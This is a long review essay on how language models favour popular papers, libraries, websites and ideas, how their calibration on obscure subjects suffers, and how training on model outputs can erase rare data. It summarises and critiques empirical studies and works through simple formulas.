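Citations are a convenient test because databases record how often each paper has been cited. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, without using search. Of about 275,000 suggestions, 43% matched a real publication. About 90% of those matches were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. Over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' real references.

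The matching step could have produced some of this. A model is more likely to get a famous paper's title right, and a garbled reference to an obscure paper counts as invented and is left out of the comparison. To check, Algaba and colleagues compared the matched suggestions with an equal number of each paper's most cited real references. The suggestions still had more citations. They were also about as close to the paper's subject as the real references were, so GPT-4o was choosing famous papers on the right subject.

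Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, gave six models more context. They hid one citation sentence at a time in 1,746 papers from 2025 conferences on language technology, and asked the models to replace the missing citations with the same number of real papers. The papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the ones originally cited, depending on the model. The difference was largest for sentences that supported a claim. It was much smaller for sentences that disagreed with the cited work, where two models chose less-cited papers than the originals. The abstract suggests that the preference for popular papers grows stronger in critical citations, but the detailed results show this only for older papers.

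Timing probably explains part of this gap. The conference papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't suggest the newest work, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

Authors have biases too. In the same study, 7% to 10% of the authors' citations went to their own work or that of direct co-authors, compared with at most 1.6% of the models' citations. A model may therefore lead a researcher to good work outside their circle, although that work is likely to be well known already.

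The result also depends on what researchers compare the models with. In *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), models asked for key literature in fields such as machine learning suggested papers with fewer citations than the field's landmarks, though they still preferred highly cited papers to less cited ones. An ordinary reference list contains many minor papers, so a model can seem biased towards famous papers when compared with such a list but not when compared with a list of classics.

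### Do models agree when they can't see who is famous?

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tried to keep fame from influencing which papers models cite. They took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, each with 50 to 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. In each request, a model received 30 of the papers at random and could cite at most ten in a short review or opinion piece.

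Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all favoured the same papers. The 12 most cited papers received between 23% and 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. A single shared ranking explained 68% to 73% of the variation in the models' preferences. Models from different companies agreed with each other almost as much as models from the same company, so using several companies' models would remove less than half of the excess concentration.

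It isn't clear whether this is popularity bias. The titles and abstracts were real, so the models' training data may have included these papers and praise for them. Or the models may have similar criteria for what a citable paper looks like. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both explanations open. Using tests that included paraphrasing the text, they attributed about 90% of one model's preferences to the content of the papers, but a model could also recognise a paper from its content.

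Eight human experts did the same task, choosing ten papers out of thirty, for 53 of the requests, and their pooled choices were indistinguishable from random picks. One expert handled 41 of the 53, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. Nearly random choices are also an odd standard for good judgement. The comparison supports the claim that the models share a preference, but not that the preference is bad.

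### Python and other familiar tools

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library (a package of ready-made code). All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most often. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it.

The researchers also point out that each model used only 32 to 39 of the thousands of available libraries. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reference solutions used only 34. The models did, however, rely more on the most familiar libraries than the people who wrote those solutions.

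Choices of programming language are a better test. The researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading system that must respond very quickly, and asked for the initial code. Python was still the main choice in 58% of cases, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory. When the researchers asked the same models to list the best technologies for each project, the lists poorly predicted what the models then used. So the preference for Python can't come entirely from a lack of information about the alternatives.

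Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, measured how well models program rather than what they choose to use. They asked five models to solve 3,011 puzzles from the website LeetCode in each of nine languages and recorded how often the first attempt passed. The table shows the results for two of the models, along with the number of GitHub repositories in each language that have more than 100 stars.

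| Language | Repositories | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 80% | 68% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 76% | 65% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79% | 69% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 79% | 69% |
| Go | 45,000 | 77% | 50% |
| C | 42,000 | 68% | 59% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71% | 52% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24% | 1% |
| Racket | 450 | 21% | 17% |

Popularity matters most for the least popular languages in the table. DeepSeek-V3, the stronger model, did nearly as well in Go as in Python, though Python has four times as many popular repositories. Both models did badly in Erlang and Racket. These results would make sense if a model needs a certain amount of code to learn a language and gains little from more. The table can't show where that point is, because it has no languages with between 1,200 and 38,000 repositories. Some of the Erlang failures may also have come from getting the website's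 required format wrong. That could explain why another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved no Erlang puzzles and why nearly all its attempts failed to compile.

In a second test, coding assistants built whole applications. The assistants typically needed one or two rounds of correction with mainstream tools and often five to ten with niche ones. Gu and colleagues write that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even where other tools suited the job better, but their method can't show this because they told the assistants which tools to use. They also acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of AI from advantages that popular languages already had.

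Together, the two studies make the preference for Python look more reasonable. If a model writes working Python more often than working Rust, a user who can't repair the code may be better off with Python. But working code in the wrong language is still a poor result for a system that has to be fast. Programmers who follow the models' choices would also add more Python to the web, and later models may learn from it.

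### Does AI search cite less popular websites?

A model that searches the web doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI systems, then looked up each cited website in a list of the million most visited.

| System | Cited sites among the million most visited |
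|---|---|
| Google's ordinary results | 89% |
| GPT-4o Search, which always searches | 86% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 85% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 84% |
| Gemini with Google Search | 83% |
| GPT-4o, with search optional | 81% |

All five AI systems cited less popular sites than Google did, but the differences were only 3 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4o with optional search is a partial exception because it leaned towards very popular sites and unlisted ones, with less in between. It cited the largest share of sites from outside the top million, but the listed sites it cited had a median rank of 1,124, compared with 2,352 for Google.

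It also cited nothing in response to a typical query, because it usually answered from memory. Training data matters most in those answers, but they contain no citations to measure.

Later studies partly agree. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), based on 14,212 queries, found that AI search moved visibility away from popular and institutional websites, but towards sites Google owns, so citing less popular sites doesn't guarantee that citations spread over more owners. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of results for the same query. The domains cited in the overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page.

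After pages are chosen, the model also determines how much of each one to use in its answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Huang and colleagues of five AI search systems on 11,000 real queries. Wikipedia was the most cited domain, and the answers drew on it more heavily than its share of the citations would suggest. Wikipedia's clear, general style could explain this as easily as its prominence in training data.

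AI search also varies more between runs than ordinary search. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries two months later, AI Overviews cited only 18% of the same pages, compared with 45% for ordinary results. This variation may spread visits over more websites than any single answer would, though the researchers didn't measure that.

### How alike are models' answers?

Popular answers can also crowd out others when a question has no correct answer. In an example from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each responded 50 times to the request "Write a metaphor involving time". The researchers reported two main clusters of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They also compared the embeddings of responses to many other requests and found a similarity above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in about 61% of pairs. They took this as a sign that models converge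 on the same ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the two clusters describe the data inaccurately. They had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 responses from the original study. About 90% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. With these labels, the answers look more concentrated on the most common comparison than they did with two clusters, but they also include dozens of rare alternatives.

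They also object that the original study compared responses to the same request with responses to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two relevant answers to one question will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's figure was 61%, two to three times as high, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison implied.

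Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and a large majority of human writers might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Time was also one of the topics, out of 12 tested, on which models' answers varied least, so it makes models look more uniform than most topics would.

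*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measures variety in models' claims about the world instead of their wording. Newer models generally showed more variety, and giving models retrieved documents increased it further. On topics specific to one country, the models' own knowledge matched English sources better than sources in the local language. This looks like popularity bias, since English dominates the web, although better coverage in English could also explain part of it.

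### What makes a model repeat or exaggerate popularity?

Several stages of building and using a model can favour a popular answer. The simplest cause is exposure, meaning that the training text contains more of it. Likelihood training, the usual method of pretraining, should then teach the model to repeat the text's proportions without exaggerating them. Suppose that, in hypothetical training text, 60% of metaphors for time are rivers, 25% thieves and 15% weavers. The model's average loss is:

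loss = −(0.60 ln q₁ + 0.25 ln q₂ + 0.15 ln q₃)

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the probabilities that the model gives to the three metaphors. The loss is lowest, at 0.94, when they are 60%, 25% and 15%. If the model gives the river metaphor 90% and the others 5% each, the loss rises to 1.26, so training pushes the model back towards the original shares. A model that has seen too little of the rarer metaphors may still favour the most common one.

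Sampling can exaggerate the proportions afterwards. Developers set a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 100%. Temperature acts on one token at a time, but if a single token decides the metaphor, the shares become:

| Metaphor | In the text, and at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 70% | 81% | 100% |
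| Thief | 25% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Weaver | 15% | 10% | 5% | 0% |

At very low temperatures, the model picks the river every time, even though it has learned the proportions perfectly. Consistent with this, Twist and colleagues found that models with a default temperature of 0.6 to 0.7 used fewer different libraries than models with a default of 1. But the first group were all open models and the second all closed ones, so something else about them may explain the difference.

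Low temperature can't explain the river metaphors, because Schaeffer and colleagues used a temperature of 1. They also used a setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, which removes some unusual answers but probably not enough to produce an 80% majority.

Preference tuning is the part of post-training that rewards answers people or other models like. In a common version of the method, each answer's new share is proportional to:

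old share × e^(reward / β)

β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If the river earns a reward 0.5 higher than the others and β is 0.5, its share rises from 60% to 80%. If raters are tired of rivers and its reward is 0.5 lower, its share falls to 36%. So preference tuning can either increase or reduce popularity bias, depending on what the raters like.

These studies provide little evidence about the direction of the effect because almost all the models in them, including the two Olmo models, had already been through post-training. Testing the same model before and after post-training would help, and the Allen Institute publishes both versions of its Olmo models.

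In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, asking models for originality seems to have made the most popular idea less frequent without adding many new ones. When the researchers told models to avoid clichés or to pick something other than the obvious metaphor, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

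### How to isolate the filter's effect

A model trained on the raw web would probably recommend Python and compare time to a river too. To find out how much filtering adds to this bias, researchers could train two identical models on the same number of tokens, one from filtered pages and one from a random sample of the unfiltered pages. Both sets would have to be large enough to train each model without repeating any text. They would then count how often each name or website appears in the two sets and compare the models' answers to the same open-ended questions.

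The comparison could use a simple formula:

odds in the model's answers = constant × (odds in the training text)^b

If b is 1, the model repeats the proportions in its data. If b is greater than 1, it exaggerates them, and if b is less than 1, it makes them more even. For example, if a filter triples the odds in favour of a large town over a village, the odds in the model's answers also triple when b is 1, but rise only by a factor of 1.7 when b is 0.5. A temperature of 0.7 raises b from 1 to 1.43, so the odds rise by a factor of 4.8. Testing at a temperature of 1, before any post-training, would keep temperature and post-training from distorting the result.

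Some of the models already exist. Mohri and colleagues trained models on raw and filtered web pages, Ben Allal and colleagues trained them on all code and on starred code, and Badoni and colleagues trained them on well-linked and obscure websites. All three groups reported losses and test scores, which don't show whose work a model would recommend. The models have at most a few billion parameters, so they may be too small to write useful recommendations. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities that each model gives to a list of candidate names, which should include the moderately well-known ones that the Innsbruck sample left out.

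## Are models overconfident about obscure subjects?

In most tests so far, language models are overconfident about obscure subjects. Their accuracy drops as a subject becomes less well known, while their confidence hardly changes. Larger models, reasoning and search have narrowed the accuracy gap since 2022 but haven't closed it. No study appears to have tested whether choosing training data by popularity makes the overconfidence worse.

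### How to measure overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Its confidence can be the probability it assigns to the words of its answer or a percentage it states when asked.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into buckets by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and average the gaps. Bigger buckets count for more. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (2023) uses this standard formula:

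ECE = (n₁/n) × |accuracy₁ − confidence₁| + (n₂/n) × |accuracy₂ − confidence₂| + …

Here n₁ is the number of answers in the first bucket and n is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on famous subjects with 90% confidence and gets 88 right, then answers 100 on obscure subjects with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.185, and the obscure questions contribute 0.175 of that. If 90% of the questions had been on famous subjects, the same model would have looked much better calibrated, with an error of 0.053.

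ECE can also hide the problem completely. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bucket cancel out. If a model gives every answer 80% confidence but is right on 95% of questions about famous subjects and 65% of an equal number about obscure ones, its ECE is zero. Researchers therefore need to calculate the error separately for famous and obscure subjects.

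### How much do models know about obscure subjects?

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned entities from both the question and its answer. It estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects whose popularity is measured by Wikipedia page views. Retrieval, or giving the model relevant documents to read, helped most with the least popular subjects.

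The strongest models now store most rare facts on Wikipedia but still have trouble recalling them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage or answer a question placed directly after it, and as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. The table compares Google's Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

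| | Most viewed | Least viewed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Larger models store far more facts. Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Even a little-visited Wikipedia page is more prominent than most of the web, so these figures probably understate the gap for truly obscure subjects. *LUMOS* (2026) tested entities that appeared only once in the models' training corpus. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%, a 7-billion-parameter model got 54% right and a 32-billion-parameter model got 68%. The smaller model also answered less consistently about these entities than about frequently mentioned ones.

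Researchers disagree about whether reasoning helps with rare subjects. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested small models on matching names in a text to the right database entries. Reasoning alone made no significant difference for rare entities, but reasoning combined with retrieval did. With both, a 4-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary 8-billion-parameter one overall and beat it by 5 to 7 points on rare entities.

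Both findings make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. Small models store fewer rare facts, so they have less to find.

Models often give incomplete answers about obscure subjects. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asked about little-known facts on which sources disagree. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer for 97% to 98% of the facts. But open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave every account only 5% of the time, and the best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52% of the time. In some cases, reasoning made a model present one account as the consensus and leave out the other.

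### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

The clearest evidence that confidence doesn't follow accuracy comes from product recommendations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the products that models recommended existed in a shop's catalogue, and grouped users by the popularity of the item each model was trying to predict. On Amazon data, the share of recommendations that existed fell from 52% for popular items to 28% for unpopular ones with a Mistral model, and from 50% to 40% with Claude. Average confidence hardly changed, and expected calibration error (ECE) for the unpopular items reached 0.59 with Mistral and 0.35 with Claude. Dropping recommendations with low stated confidence reduced the share of invented products by at most 1.65 percentage points across 48 settings.

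Rare diseases show a similar pattern. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on the rarest. Its stated confidence was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the probabilities it assigned to its own words tended to be lower for right answers. These comparisons rest on few correct answers, because the models' first choice was right in at most 5% of the rarest cases.

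In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. Average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765.

According to the researchers, wrong answers tend to be more popular than right ones, but this depends on the question. When ChatGPT got a birthplace wrong, the typical city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right one. When it got a director wrong, the typical person it named had pages in only 5 languages, compared with 21 for the right one. A big city is a sensible guess when you don't know where someone was born, but ChatGPT's high confidence in such guesses is a problem.

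Models were more confident in a wrong answer about films and songs when Wikipedia often mentioned that answer alongside the subject. The correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.66, depending on the model, and didn't weaken between the 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The correlation was close to zero for basketball players. The models are now fairly old, and these correlations don't establish that popularity causes overconfidence.

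Most of the overconfidence in that study was easy to correct. A small program that learned to convert the model's confidence into a more accurate figure cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.052. Also giving the program data on how often Wikipedia mentions the subject and answer together lowered ECE only slightly further, to 0.050, but helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

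### Do models trust familiar names over the evidence?

Familiar names can mislead a model even when the right answer is among the options, but the effect is smaller than the reported figures suggest. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave models the same multiple-choice questions with different wrong options. For the version in which every wrong option was more popular than the right answer, they report a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the popularity of the chosen option. Much of this correlation is built into the test, because any mistake meant choosing a more popular option.

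Accuracy is a fairer measure. Replacing randomly chosen wrong options with popular ones lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Four smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, scored about the same or slightly higher. The researchers suggest that famous names with little connection to the question are easy to rule out, but this doesn't explain why the stronger models did worse.

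The study also found that confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy fell from 45% for unpopular choices to 3% for the most popular ones. The test design exaggerates this gap too, because famous choices were usually wrong. Right answers were rarely famous, and several versions of the test used famous wrong options.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when a document contradicted something learned in training, all five models tested were less likely to follow the document if the fact was popular. But in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models used a text to label details about public figures, and they never relied on memory when the text explicitly contradicted it. The results may differ because a request to label a text makes it clear that the text should decide the answer.

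Familiarity also affects whether a model answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Changing these signals could make a model refuse questions about people it knew, or invent details about people it didn't. A name that is just familiar enough to trigger recognition could therefore lead to a made-up answer, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

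### Why facts that appear once cause errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that some errors about obscure facts follow from learning to predict text well. Their result covers facts that no rule can predict, such as birthdays. It applies to base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training.

The proof uses an estimate that grew out of Alan Turing's work. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about birthdays mentioned only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about birthdays the model has never seen.

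A model that imitates the text faithfully will produce statements about unseen birthdays at about the same rate. It has no information about which of 365 dates is right, so nearly all of these statements will be false. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be about 20% or more, even if every statement in the training text was true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability:

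error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered only once in the training data, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million.

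A model can avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it no longer imitates the text, and δ is large. Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" only when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because nine of the ten they examined give no credit for that answer. On the obscure questions in the earlier example, which the model gets right 35% of the time, guessing earns an average of 0.35 points per question and admitting uncertainty earns nothing. If the tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose an average of 0.30 points per question.

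Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on small models. In the simplest, which predict each word from the previous word, the rate of invented statements rose from about 0% to 50% as the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%. They also trained larger models on fictional biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced one model's invented statements by about 40%, but made it less well calibrated.

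Repeating selected examples resembles developers giving favoured sources extra weight. It may reduce errors by making a model more likely to talk about what appears most often in its training data, and the researchers warn that models could come to favour the repeated facts. Late repetition increased fabrications in two other models, which improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came early instead.

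### What filtering does to facts that appear once

A filter can raise or lower the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, because it removes some of those facts completely but also cuts some facts that appeared twice down to one appearance.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts. It mentions 100 facts once, 100 facts twice and 70 famous facts ten times each. One filter keeps half of all statements at random. Another favours famous subjects and keeps 70% of statements about the famous facts and 10% of the rest. The table shows the average results.

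| Corpus | Statements | Facts seen once | Share of statements | Obscure facts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 200 |
| After random filter | 500 | 101 | 20% | 125 |
| After filter favouring famous subjects | 520 | 28 | 5% | 29 |

The random filter removes half of the facts seen once but replaces them with facts that used to appear twice, so the share of facts seen once doubles. The filter that favours famous subjects halves that share, which lowers the minimum error rate in the theory, but it does so by removing 171 of the 200 obscure facts.

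The lower rate applies only if people ask about subjects in the proportions found in the filtered text, but some people will still ask about the missing facts. A filter biased towards popular subjects can therefore make a model look more reliable by the theory's measure while making it less useful to those people.

Removing duplicates can have a similar effect to the random filter. If three websites carry the same obituary and a developer keeps one copy, a birthday that appeared three times now appears once. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists this among the ways that curation may change how often facts appear. The theory doesn't predict exactly how much harm this does, because it assumes that training examples are independent, and copies aren't.

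### Calibration as matching people's tastes

In research on recommender systems, calibration can also mean that a system's outputs match the proportions of people's tastes. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed this use in a 2018 paper, *Calibrated Recommendations*. If 70% of the films a person has watched are romances and 30% are action films, a calibrated list of recommendations has roughly the same mix. One way to measure the mismatch is:

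mismatch = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

The p values are the shares in the person's history, and the q values are the shares in the recommendations. A list that is 70% romance scores 0, and one that is 90% romance scores 0.15.

For a language model, matching proportions means giving different answers as often as people would, which is a separate skill from having accurate confidence. Suppose 60% of writers would compare time to a river and 40% would choose something else. A model that always makes the river comparison gets the proportions wrong, but its confidence is accurate if it estimates a 60% chance that any given writer would choose a river.

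A model can also be overconfident when its answers match its sources. In the earlier example of the village bridge, eight of ten web pages gave the correct opening year. A model that gives that year in 80% of its answers matches the pages exactly, but it is overconfident if it claims to be 95% sure each time.

Kalai and Vempala measure calibration by comparing how often a model produces a statement with how often the statement appears in natural text, so a model can be calibrated in their sense and still state falsehoods.

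### Does curation make models overconfident?

No study appears to show that favouring popular sources makes a model's confidence less accurate. The closest evidence comes from *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of 240 million and one billion parameters on nine mixtures of data. Its comparisons included one between FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered for educational value, and RefinedWeb, which is filtered with simple rules.

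Calibration here is the correlation between a model's average confidence and its accuracy across a group of tests. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller model's correlation fell from 0.68 when trained on RefinedWeb to −0.12 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, although its accuracy rose by 5 points. The larger model's correlation rose by 0.16, but its accuracy fell by 4.4 points.

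These results are mixed, and the measure is crude. That group has only four tests, so chance can change the correlation a lot. The correlation also doesn't detect uniform overconfidence, since a model that is always 30 points too confident would score a perfect 1. The researchers didn't separate famous subjects from obscure ones, so their results can't show whether filtering harms confidence more on obscure subjects.

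The experiment outlined earlier, which compares a model trained on filtered text with one trained on a random sample, would test this directly. Researchers could group facts by how often they appeared before filtering, ask both models about them, and compare their ECE in each group. The groups should include facts that the filter removed completely, since a count based on the filtered corpus would miss them.

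## Does training on people's favourite outputs cause model collapse?

If each new model learns only from the outputs people liked best from the previous model, the outputs become less varied each round until only the best-liked kind is left. Researchers have proved this for an idealised model, and small image and text generators show the same trend. Adding enough original data in each round stops the narrowing partway. Today's web is closer to this case, because about three-quarters of crawlable pages contain no AI-generated text. But developers also filter human-written text, and a rough calculation suggests that this filtering can matter much more than repeated training on model outputs.

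### What model collapse means

Model collapse is a loss of quality or variety in successive models trained on the outputs of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the long tail of the data, from late collapse, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

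They demonstrated the effect on OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta. They first trained it further on a small collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, and they trained the next generation on those continuations instead of the original text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

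The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Like a low temperature, beam search favours common phrasing, so it probably caused some of the loss.

### Why the long tail goes first

Rare things can disappear by chance, even if a model learns the proportions of its training text perfectly. Suppose a corpus mentions the founding year of a village once. A model that writes a new corpus of the same size will mention that year once on average, but 37% of the time it won't mention it at all. If the next model trains only on the new corpus, it then can't learn the year or pass it on. If the fact survives, it can still be lost in the same way in the next round.

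| Mentions in the original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

Nobody in this example prefers famous facts. They last longer only because they start with more copies.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that this process eventually leaves a single item, and that an item's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. The proof assumes that each model trains only on its predecessor's output. (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025), in *Author Correction*, fixed an error in how the paper had stated this assumption.)

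The process would take a very long time to finish. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that the number of generations is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare facts could disappear much sooner. The percentages in the table depend on how many times a fact appears and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so a fact that appears once is likely to be gone within a few generations even if the corpus is enormous.

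### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Older data stays on the web when a company trains a new model, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data with new model outputs in each generation against adding those outputs to all the earlier data. In each generation, they trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short stories at a kindergarten reading level.

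The models became steadily worse at predicting real stories when researchers replaced the data, but stayed as good as the first or improved slightly when researchers accumulated it. Dataset size didn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

A simplified linear model shows why. If the first model's error counts as 1, then after n generations the error is:

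- n, if each dataset replaces the last
- at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, if each dataset is purely synthetic but as large as the accumulated one would be
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if all the data accumulates

After ten generations, these sums are 10, 2.9 and 1.5. The first two grow without limit, while the last never exceeds about 1.64.

Accumulation also makes rare facts behave much like songs in the Pólya urn, where each new download goes to a song in proportion to its downloads so far. A fact's share of the pool moves around at first and then settles. The fact may become rarer or more common, but its original mention stays in the pool.

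Some uncommon features still disappeared in these experiments. In image generators trained on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in the main ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to vary in smaller details such as glasses and accessories. A low average error can therefore hide the loss of uncommon features.

The result may not apply to language models for two further reasons. The "real" stories were written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment began with text that was probably less varied than human writing. Developers also train on only a small part of the accumulated web, so an obscure page can stay in the archive without ever reaching a model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that loss appears to stabilise when models train on a sample of the accumulated data, but that nobody has proved it.

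### Eight meanings of one term

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, a catastrophic increase, error that grows without limit, shrinking variety, and the disappearance of rare data. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

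The jackrabbit experiment has the same ambiguity. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the average error in an earlier version of that paper rose and then levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's, so later models were clearly worse but did not keep getting worse.

They conclude that a catastrophic rise in error is unlikely, because developers add real data, improve their filters and keep old data. They do expect models to lose some rare data, though they don't know how much or how fast. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the paper isn't an independent assessment of those experiments. I still find the distinction between average error and the loss of rare data persuasive, because the face experiment shows that a model can lose rare data while its average error stays modest.

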